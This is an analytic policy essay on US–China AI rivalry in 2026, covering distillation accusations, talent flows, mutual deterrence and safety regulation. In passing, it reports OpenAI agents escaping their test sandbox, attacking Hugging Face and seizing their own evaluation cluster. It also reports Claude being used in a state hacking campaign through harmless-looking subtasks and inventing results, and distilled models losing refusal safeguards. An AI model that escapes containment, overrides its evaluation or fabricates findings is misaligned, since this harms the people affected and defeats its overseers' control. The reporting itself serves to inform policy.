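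Distillation is much worse at giving a model broad knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied its style well enough to impress human judges, but improved little at tasks the examples didn't cover. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from trillions of words. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, the Brookings fellow, said that curbs on distillation mainly affect the later stage, post-training, while lost computing power affects pretraining.

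An outside developer also sees less of the teacher model's output than the model's owner does. A model asked for the capital of Australia might give Canberra a probability of 92% and Sydney 6%. The owner can train a student model on both figures, but an outside developer usually sees only the word "Canberra". Companies also hide much of the reasoning that leads to an answer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to make biological weapons. A distilled model can learn how to solve problems without learning when to refuse. Developers could add new safeguards, but most leading Chinese developers have published no safety evaluations, so outsiders often can't tell whether they have done so.

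### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, The Next Web reported. Anthropic followed on 23 February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

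| Company accused by Anthropic | Date of accusation | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |

By September, Anthropic put the number of suspicious exchanges at nearly 200 million, though some of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic had linked the earlier campaigns to particular companies partly by matching account data to the public profiles of senior staff. The evidence sounds strong, but outsiders can't check most of it.

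The US government made the same accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told federal agencies that groups, most of them Chinese, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He conceded that the copies lacked the originals' full abilities, according to The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026).

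On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than saying it ordered them.

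Beijing's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry said that companies everywhere use distillation, that American developers had distilled Chinese models too, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The complaint of a double standard is fair for distillation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to get around another company's terms and its ban on Chinese customers. Moonshot denied that distillation explained its Kimi K3 model and credited design changes.

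Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment, according to Reuters. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator what kinds of distillation are allowed. A published Chinese rule that stopped some of these campaigns would be good evidence that Beijing will restrain its companies at Washington's request.

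### Its share of Chinese progress

An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. All three sources had a stake in the question, and so does Anthropic.

Chinese developers can't have replaced pretraining with answers from Claude, because there were too few exchanges. If each exchange gave 2,000 tokens of useful text, which is a guess, 16 million exchanges gave 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. Even 200 million exchanges would give less than 3% of that total.

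Those answers could still have provided much of the companies' post-training data. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are almost a fifth of the number of examples it used to teach reasoning to its smaller models, and the other companies collected far more. The answers were also cheap, since 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million at $15 per million tokens, a plausible price for a strong model.

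The Institute for Progress estimated an expected lag of 13 months and an observed lag of six and a half, so distillation shortened the lag by at most six and a half months. The effect may be much smaller, because the expected lag depends on how fast AI is improving. If effective compute grew thirtyfold a year instead of twelvefold, the expected lag would be about 10 months, and distillation could account for at most about three and a half. If better Chinese engineering also shortened the lag, distillation's share would be smaller still.

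The effects of American companies' defences against distillation are better evidence of how much Chinese companies relied on it. By late November 2026, Zhipu had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, partly because of these defences, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said the defences had slowed Moonshot, which had started to distil models from Google and Meta instead. The defences would probably not have slowed either company if distillation had been only a minor convenience. But Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 that month, building on an existing model, so it could make some progress without GLM-5.5.

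Moonshot's switch to a different teacher model also shows why one company's defences have a limited effect. If Anthropic completely closes its models to distillers and a rival's model is almost as good, a Chinese developer loses only the difference in quality between the two. American companies would have to act together, because distillers would move to whichever company had weaker defences.

Distillation alone can't put China ahead. Bessent made this point in September, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", in Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). A developer that relies on distillation trails its teacher by roughly

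lag = time before the teacher's release + time to copy it

Distillation can't begin until a company releases its model, so it helps China least with models that companies use only internally, which may include the most dangerous ones. If copying takes four months, the lag is four months when an American company releases its model at once, and 10 months when the company first keeps the model private for six. Stealing the weights can avoid this delay because it can be done before release.

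### Researchers who stay and researchers who leave

Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that a rival cannot get by studying a model, including which ideas failed. If a laboratory tries 20 methods to find one that works, a former employee who remembers which one worked could save a new employer the other 19 trials. Two senior appointments in 2025 probably brought such knowledge to China. ByteDance put Wu Yonghui, previously at Google DeepMind, in charge of its basic AI research, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and later made him its chief AI scientist.

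In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University examined the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, mostly for about a year. Closing American universities to Chinese students would therefore have done little to stop DeepSeek.

It might have done more harm to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, which implies that only about 2% left each year. The figure is weaker evidence about younger researchers, who may never come. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that China employed 28% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022, up from 11% in 2019, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%.

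American policy has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come to the United States. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers. Officials later said the fee didn't apply to students already in the country who switched to that visa, which exempts most Chinese graduates of American universities. Companies that pay researchers millions can afford the fee for other hires, but universities and small start-ups often can't. The number of Chinese students in the United States had already fallen from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25.

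China is also trying to keep its researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and according to other reports, some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Beijing seems to fear losing secrets as much as Washington does, which suggests that China has some worth protecting.

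### Published papers and open models

Ideas also cross the border legally, in both directions. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every leading Chinese language model builds on it. The transformer uses shortcuts between layers that a team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory popularized in 2015. DeepSeek published the training method behind R1, and American researchers quickly adopted it.

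Chinese developers now give away more of their best models than their American rivals do. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Chinese models are usually months behind the American frontier, so using them saves American companies money but doesn't show the leading ones how to build stronger models. Published methods are more useful to a leading company, because it can apply them with more computing power than their inventors had.

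American laboratories have become more secretive about their methods. This protects a lead, but outsiders, including Chinese officials and American safety researchers, know less about what the laboratories are building.

### The order of June 2026

The US government has responded to distillation mainly with information and threats. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies, and in July Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a House bill introduced in April, would address distillation directly. So far the companies' own defences seem to have had more effect.

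The government went much further in restricting foreign access on June 12, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

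The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. It said other public models could find the same simple flaws. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June after reviewing what it called the "diversion risks", according to a notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

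The order shows that the US government can cut off a leading model within hours, faster than it has managed with chips. But such a measure is hard to keep in place. Anthropic's American customers also lost access to the models for 18 days, and a permanent ban would stop foreign researchers from working on their employers' newest systems. Many of these researchers would be Chinese, and some would presumably go home with what they knew, so the ban could cause the kind of leak it was meant to prevent.

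### What leaks do to each strategy

Distillation matters most while companies sell access to their best models. If they keep stronger models for their own research, distillers won't be able to use those models, and the security of weights will matter more. Researchers who change employers probably pass on less in any one year, but what they teach stays useful after a stolen model is out of date.

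An entente has the most to lose. It plans to use its lead to make AI safe, which means holding a very powerful model for months without releasing it, and the model could be stolen at any time. If the chance of theft is q each month, the chance that it is still secure after n months is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the risk of theft were 5% a month, an invented figure, the chance of no theft would be about 74% after six months and 54% after a year. A longer lead therefore allows more time for safety work but also for theft. Supporters of the entente have good reason to make SL5 security a condition of the strategy, even if it slows their own developers. Chip controls can't replace that security, though they would limit how many copies of a stolen model China could run.

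Mutual deterrence (MAIM) requires some leaks, because each government must know roughly what the other is building. It can learn this from a spy in a laboratory, a returning researcher or a published paper. If American companies reached SL5, Beijing might have to guess what they were building, and frightened officials could guess wrongly. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep weights away from terrorists, so their strategy seems to call for something like SL3, which would stop criminals but not all of a foreign state's spies. However, a state that can see a model can often steal it too, which removes much of its reason for sabotage.

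Leaks could help a treaty by weakening the reason to race. Much of V, the value of controlling superintelligence in the earlier calculation about cheating, comes from being the only one to have it. If a rival can copy the system within months, V is smaller and cheating is less tempting. But model weights would be a danger during a halt, because MIRI's draft lets companies keep running existing models, and a thief would need far fewer chips to run a model than to train it. The two governments would have to agree on how to guard the weights.

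The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would also rely on interviews with researchers and on whistleblowers to find forbidden research. China's travel limits and a permanent American ban on foreign staff would make it harder for researchers to talk and leave each government with fewer people who know how the other country's laboratories work.

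## Whether events bore out the premises of mutual deterrence

In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that mutual deterrence (MAIM) already described relations between the great powers. If so, later events should show that governments fear a rival's AI project, can monitor and disable it, and are prepared to threaten it. By December 2026 there was good evidence that states can damage data centres and break into companies' networks, but very little evidence that Washington or Beijing meant to stop the other from building superintelligence.

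### Neither government called the other's project intolerable

The United States gave China ample reason for alarm. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared the task to the Manhattan Project, and in September 2026 he told a reporter, "Whoever wins AI wins." The Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) connects these statements to the warning by Hendrycks and his co-authors that a bid for monopoly would provoke sabotage. The connection is strained, because the Genesis Mission mainly gives government scientists better AI, data and supercomputers. Still, a Chinese government that feared for its survival could have used the order's wording to justify a protest or a threat.

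Beijing doesn't appear to have done so. On 9 September 2026, the day after US agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning complained of smears but said the two AI powers should cooperate more, according to Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao. In a July speech quoted by MIRI, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", a danger that could come from any country's AI.

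Chinese scholars write in much the same way. In June 2026 the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University published a set of essays on AI in the two countries, including one that compares their paths to AGI. CISS is therefore familiar with the subject, but it presents AI safety as a field for cooperation. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University has proposed replacing mutually assured destruction with "Mutually Assured Survival", according to China-US Focus' *The AI Arms Race, the “TikTok Model,” and Mutually Assured Survival* (2026). No Chinese official or leading strategist seems to have responded to MAIM by name. These scholars often write for American readers and have reason to sound conciliatory. Chinese military planners may be more worried but would be unlikely to publish their views.

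American officials have come closer to the first premise. Under Biden, the belief that whoever reached AGI first would seize lasting dominance became popular in Washington, and policy, according to Transformer, came to focus on slowing China by denying it chips. Denying chips is the mildest way to hold back a rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja list the fragile chip supply chain among the weaknesses a hostile state could exploit.

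The Trump administration then approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies. A government that thought Chinese superintelligence would end its independence would surely refuse export licences before it considered sabotage, since refusing is legal, easy and unlikely to start a war. The approvals are therefore strong evidence that Washington saw no intolerable Chinese project in 2026, but weaker evidence about what it would do if it saw one. It kept back its best chips, and it may have thought China too far behind to worry about. Chan had told Congress that Chinese policymakers weren't aiming for AGI.

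### What a rival can see

A large data centre is hard to hide. By the figures used earlier for a treaty, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as nearly 60,000 American homes. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large American sites from permits, company announcements and satellite images of their cooling equipment. A foreign intelligence service could do the same, probably better.

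Analysts can also trace China's AI data centres through public sources. Strider (2025), a company that sells open-source intelligence, cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 built or announced by mid-2024. It traced projects with a planned total of over 750 exaflops, compared with the government's 2025 goal of 105. Some of these projects would have opened after 2025, and some may never have opened. Such a list could help an analyst find the buildings, but not determine how many had chips in them.

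American analysts can't count China's chips accurately enough to rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s. The gap between Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the chips smuggled into China would fill 13 such clusters. Nobody has reported a hidden cluster of that size, and one would still need power and cooling.

It is harder still to see what a data centre is doing. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A foreign spy watching the data centre's power use would have learned nothing about the attack. New training methods and unreleased models are also invisible from outside, the weakness AI Frontiers pointed out in 2025.

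Human spies and hackers can fill some of these gaps. In 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI circulated a report on American data centres inside the White House, which concluded that every AI data centre was vulnerable to Chinese espionage (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the think tank CNAS, admitted in 2026 that American intelligence agencies had for decades not been organised to steal technical secrets. His remark, reported by the Canadian site Chinesepress.com, fits the view that Beijing can learn more about American projects than Washington can about Chinese ones. But American successes in China would be secret, so nobody outside government can measure the difference.

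China's AI progress may also become harder to monitor. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, predicts that Beijing will gather chips into clusters of 100,000 or more to keep up with American laboratories, which American satellites could easily spot. It also predicts that Beijing will conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, partly to avoid a clash before it is ready. If so, Washington would know where the project was but not how advanced it was, and might attack too early or too late.

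In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship, but the intelligence was false, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle 2026), which draws on CNN's reporting. The episode suggests that Washington would consider using force on short notice against Chinese property, at least over nuclear weapons and at sea. A dispute about an AI model's abilities would be harder to settle than one about a ship's cargo, which sailors can inspect by boarding the ship.

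### What attackers have shown they can do

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that cyber forces need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's technology, because such preparation is their job even when the stakes are low. The evidence supports them. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, and had kept its access to some for at least five years. The agencies thought it was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis. China denied this, and in October 2025 accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's national time.

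Data centres depend on such services, so access to a power company could be used to interrupt training. But a power cut usually delays the work without destroying it, and large data centres have backup power. No public evidence shows that Volt Typhoon chose its targets with AI in mind, either. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If the report is accurate, Beijing has already used the threat of sabotage, without a published doctrine, to deter Washington over Taiwan, which it cares about more than AI.

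In November 2025, Anthropic reported a different kind of operation, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers claimed to be doing legitimate security tests and divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The hackers got into a small number of the targets. Claude also invented some findings, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

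Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence to confirm this account. Even if it is accurate, it describes a campaign to steal information. A saboteur needs much of the same access, but must also do lasting damage to a project whose owner keeps copies and can start again. The hackers also depended on an American company that could see their activity and close their accounts. In a crisis, China would probably want to use its own models, which government tests found weaker at hacking.

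The models of 2026 are much more capable. The economist Rogoff writes in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* that during the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to leave their isolated test environment, and that the breach apparently spread to a second company. The agents also took over the cluster of computers running their own evaluation. This matters to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, because he thinks an AI takeover would follow a similar course. For MAIM, the incident is the best public evidence that hackers could take over part of a leading AI company's computing. But the agents started inside the company with many of their usual safeguards turned off, while a foreign team would first have to get in. The agents were trying to do well in a test, and nobody has reported that OpenAI lost a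 model because of them.

Better AI can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so whether it makes sabotage easier depends partly on which side has the better model. If American companies keep their best models private and use them to secure their own systems, the country most likely to attempt superintelligence could also become the hardest to sabotage by hacking.

### The Gulf data centres

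On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes that damage to debris, while Amazon said it came from a drone that struck nearby. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that about 60 of the company's services in the region stopped working properly. Banks, payment companies and ride-hailing apps had problems.

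Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the US military, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but hasn't disclosed whether the attacks affected it, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* points out. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* says the strikes knocked American military systems offline, but gives no evidence.

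The attack settles one narrow question, whether a state with fairly cheap weapons can close a modern data centre. It is less useful for judging how far an attack would delay an AI project. A rough estimate is

delay = share of the project's computing lost × time until it is replaced

Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted on 11 March, ten days after the strikes. If a developer lost a quarter of its computing for ten days, its training would fall behind by about two and a half days. Gladstone's report described a $20,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. If that site held a quarter of the developer's computing, the delay would be six weeks to three months. Delaney counts a delay of six months as success, so the attacker would have to disable several sites at once. The developer could also protect its main project by moving chips to it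 from customers.

Iran's targets were commercial sites within easy reach. An American project in Texas or a Chinese one in Inner Mongolia would be much farther from enemy launchers and could have air defences. Iran was also already at war, so it had little further escalation to fear from hitting a data centre. Its strikes therefore can't show whether China or the United States would dare to do the same in peacetime.

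The strikes may even make deterrence harder to sustain, because any company that studied them would have good reason to spread its computing over more sites or protect it better, as Frelinger and Mueller advise.

### An American proposal and the Chinese replies

Neither government has published a red line for the other's AI. The nearest thing is *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes's report for the think tank CNAS, dated 27 August 2026. He wants the US government to prepare for the possibility that China reaches AGI first. The options he discusses include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and, most dangerously, missiles and bombs. This is close to the order of escalation that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed, and Stokes, like them, thinks cyberattacks might not bring large-scale retaliation.

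Stokes doesn't claim that the government already has such a plan. He recommends indicators for tracking progress towards AGI, talks with allies and China, and exercises to work out how and when the United States might intervene. At an online event in September, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Stokes, a well-connected former official, was evidently unaware that anyone had done this work, though he might not know about secret plans. His report also weakens MAIM's first premise. According to Yam News, a Taiwanese site, he argues that the first country to reach AGI would not automatically dominate the world, because it would still have to turn AI into economic, military and political power.

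Hendrycks and Khoja predicted that norms would shift towards accepting sabotage as officials came to understand superintelligence. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, drew wide criticism for writing in TIME that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Three years later a respected Washington think tank was discussing strikes on Chinese data centres even though no such ban existed. But William Hartung of the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog, called it extremely reckless to attack a data centre over what it might be used for, and no administration official appears to have endorsed the idea.

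The Party-owned Global Times answered with an editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which compared using force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warned that China and the United States were both nuclear powers. It didn't claim a matching right to attack an American AGI project, which a newspaper might have done if its government believed in mutual sabotage. No Chinese ministry seems to have replied to Stokes.

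Hu Xijin, a former editor of the newspaper, went further, writing on social media that China should treat a military strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific. He said it should also fire conventionally armed missiles at the United States itself, according to World Journal, a newspaper owned by Taiwan's UDN group. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He said he aimed to prevent war by making the consequences of an attack obvious.

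Hu has no government post, and his proposal is closer to ordinary deterrence than to MAIM. He wants to protect China's data centres by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on each side's data centres staying vulnerable. In the earlier worked example, an official who saw a 60% chance of domination or disaster would narrowly favour a missile strike, expecting it to avoid a loss of 48 and cause a loss of 45. If Hu's threat convinced that official that the chance of retaliation was 90% instead of 50%, the expected loss from striking would rise to 77, and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. A cyberattack would still be worthwhile, because Hu's threat covers only military strikes.

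Some Chinese writers worry more about accidental war. CISS has warned that governments may increasingly mistake a failure in an AI system for a hostile act. MAIM makes this danger worse, because a government that expected covert sabotage would have more reason to suspect it whenever a training run failed. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could help ease such suspicions, if it ever operates.

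### Why there has been no known sabotage

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's attempt to train a frontier model. DeepSeek reported large-scale attacks in January 2025, just as its R1 model became famous, and temporarily limited new registrations. A Chinese security company traced attacks to American internet addresses, but hackers often work through computers in other countries. The attacks disrupted DeepSeek's public service but are not known to have affected its training. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* says that China appears to be encouraging opposition to American data centres. If true, Beijing has found a cheap way to slow American AI, but political interference falls far short of disabling a project, and Americans have their own reasons to oppose data centres, including higher electricity bills.

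Sabotage might also have happened in secret, and the victim could have mistaken it for an ordinary engineering failure. If nobody has tried sabotage, perhaps deterrence is working, neither government has recognised a bid for superintelligence, or neither thinks in these terms at all.

These explanations predict different outcomes if an American company announced that AI was doing all its research without people. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed that level of automation as the red line, and Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research within the next year or two.

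| Explanation | What it implies about 2026 | What should follow the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence works | Fear of sabotage holds back the riskiest projects | Washington stops the project or offers inspections, because it fears an attack |
| Neither side has recognised a bid | Each government thinks the other is still far from superintelligence | Beijing warns Washington, then turns to sabotage if the project continues |
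| Neither government holds the doctrine | Both treat AI as a matter of trade, spying and accidents | Beijing protests, tries to catch up or asks for talks, but makes no threat |

The lack of known sabotage barely helps distinguish these explanations, since all three predict it. The rest of the record is more useful. American companies were openly trying to build superintelligence, the president was promising to win, Washington was approving chip sales to its rival, and neither government made a public threat. If the chance of all this was 10% if deterrence was working, 50% if neither side had recognised a bid, and 60% if neither held the doctrine, someone who started out thinking the three explanations equally likely should now give them about 8%, 42% and 50%. These likelihoods are invented, but a high one for deterrence is hard to justify when no American official has cited fear of Chinese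 sabotage as a reason for restraint.

The announcement would do much more to distinguish between the other two explanations. The chance of six months then passing without a Chinese threat or any sign of sabotage might be 5% under the first explanation, 20% under the second and 80% under the third. If that happened, on these figures, the probability that neither government held the doctrine would rise from 50% to about 82%. A private Chinese warning would make this test unreliable, at least until the warning leaked.

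Hendrycks and his co-authors appear to have published no reassessment of MAIM in 2026. They could reasonably argue that the theory concerns a bid for superintelligence, that no such bid is obvious yet, and that governments may adopt the theory quickly once one is. But they could not then also claim that MAIM already described the world in 2025. Delaney's most important estimate, a 60% chance that China would carry out serious sabotage if it expected to be disempowered, also remains untested, because nothing Beijing said or did in 2026 suggests that it expected this.

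## Whether either government would slow down

A treaty on superintelligence depends on both governments fearing AI itself, which would give each a reason to hold back its own developers. A government that fears only its rival's AI has a reason to hurry its developers along. Leaders in Beijing and Washington have made statements that fit either motive, so their requirements for their own companies are better evidence than their speeches.

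### What Chinese leaders say about the danger

At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't confidently accelerate unless the brakes work. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries could make AI a "grey rhino", a large, obvious danger that people ignore. Treaty advocates should find his worry about the race encouraging. But he wanted safeguards so that China could develop AI quickly and safely, and he didn't suggest slowing down yet.

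Xi took a similar line in April 2025 at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. He said the technology brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable", in the words of the official account. He also told the country to master advanced chips and basic software.

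The clearest official statement about loss of control comes from China's cybersecurity standards committee. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, listed the risk of AI copying itself, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans". The second, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and recommended ways for people to cut off a system in an emergency. Some Chinese officials therefore take the danger that MIRI and ControlAI describe seriously. But the framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

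Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological security and critical infrastructure, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti. A ruling party could fear all of these threats without believing that an AI might ever act on its own.

### What China requires of its developers

China's binding rules mostly reflect Chen's worries. Since 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under the official standard, the company draws test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The standard covers subjects such as subversion, discrimination and privacy. A developer could pass without checking whether its model can deceive its testers or break into other computers.

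The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. They would therefore require no assessment of a model used only for AI research inside a laboratory, the use that most worries Hendrycks and Amodei. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but doesn't specifically require frontier developers to do either. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry association.

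Beijing can nevertheless stop a company from releasing a model, and it has shown it will make its companies accept delay and expense for the sake of political control. It has the legal tools and the habit of regulating, but it hasn't yet used those tools against the danger described in its own framework.

### From "hoax" to "joint guardrails"

Trump spent much of September 2026 rejecting calls for caution. In a phone call played to a Los Angeles conference, he told Huang that the fear of AI taking over was a "hoax" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). On 14 September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). Just before meeting Xi on 24 September, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says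 No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). That weekend he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Three days after the Washington summit ended, Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop AI.

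In a television interview broadcast in early November, Trump said he didn't "mind guardrails", as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, he said super intelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details, and at the same briefing he urged American communities to accept more data centres.

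The change in Trump's position is smaller than it looks. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported on 13 September that Trump was already open to some guardrails. Rules about testing, or about who may use a model for hacking, also wouldn't slow developers down, so Trump could keep both promises. His government has used its power over frontier models mainly against foreigners. The June order against two of Anthropic's models, for example, was meant to keep them from foreign nationals. If the government had feared the models themselves, it would have asked whether Americans should be using them.

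Trump also said in the November interview that China "has no guardrails". That is wrong for public chatbots, which China tests before release, a step American federal law does not require. The claim is closer to the truth if he meant rules against loss of control, but it would then apply equally to the United States.

### What the incidents changed

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Other American companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less serious incidents that summer, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

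According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the talks between the US Treasury and Beijing before the Washington summit dealt with financial stability and criminal misuse. The two governments could discuss both topics without admitting that their own companies' systems might be dangerous. In September they agreed on a channel for incidents, which is useful mainly to a country whose AI has done something its government didn't intend.

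Xi had been talking about controllable AI for years, so the incidents probably changed American rhetoric more than Chinese rhetoric. Trump went from "hoax" to "too super" in about two months, but he had other reasons to soften. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and he said he was ready to work with them on safeguards. Technical outages in the United States had also become enough of a political problem that he replaced the White House cyber director.

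The incidents don't seem to have led either government to ask the other to slow down. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had urged them to discuss moderating the speed of AI development at the September session, but neither government's account of the Washington summit mentions speed. In November, according to The Straits Times, Bessent was still arguing that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. This fear of the other side's AI encourages faster development.

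### What the two pacing proposals ask of China

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (as quoted by Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the statement asked the government to prepare for coordination, not to slow down now. An international slowdown would be of little use without China, but the statement asks nothing of Beijing in advance. A government that had not decided whether to slow down could still help develop ways of checking training runs, which would strengthen one of the premises behind a treaty.

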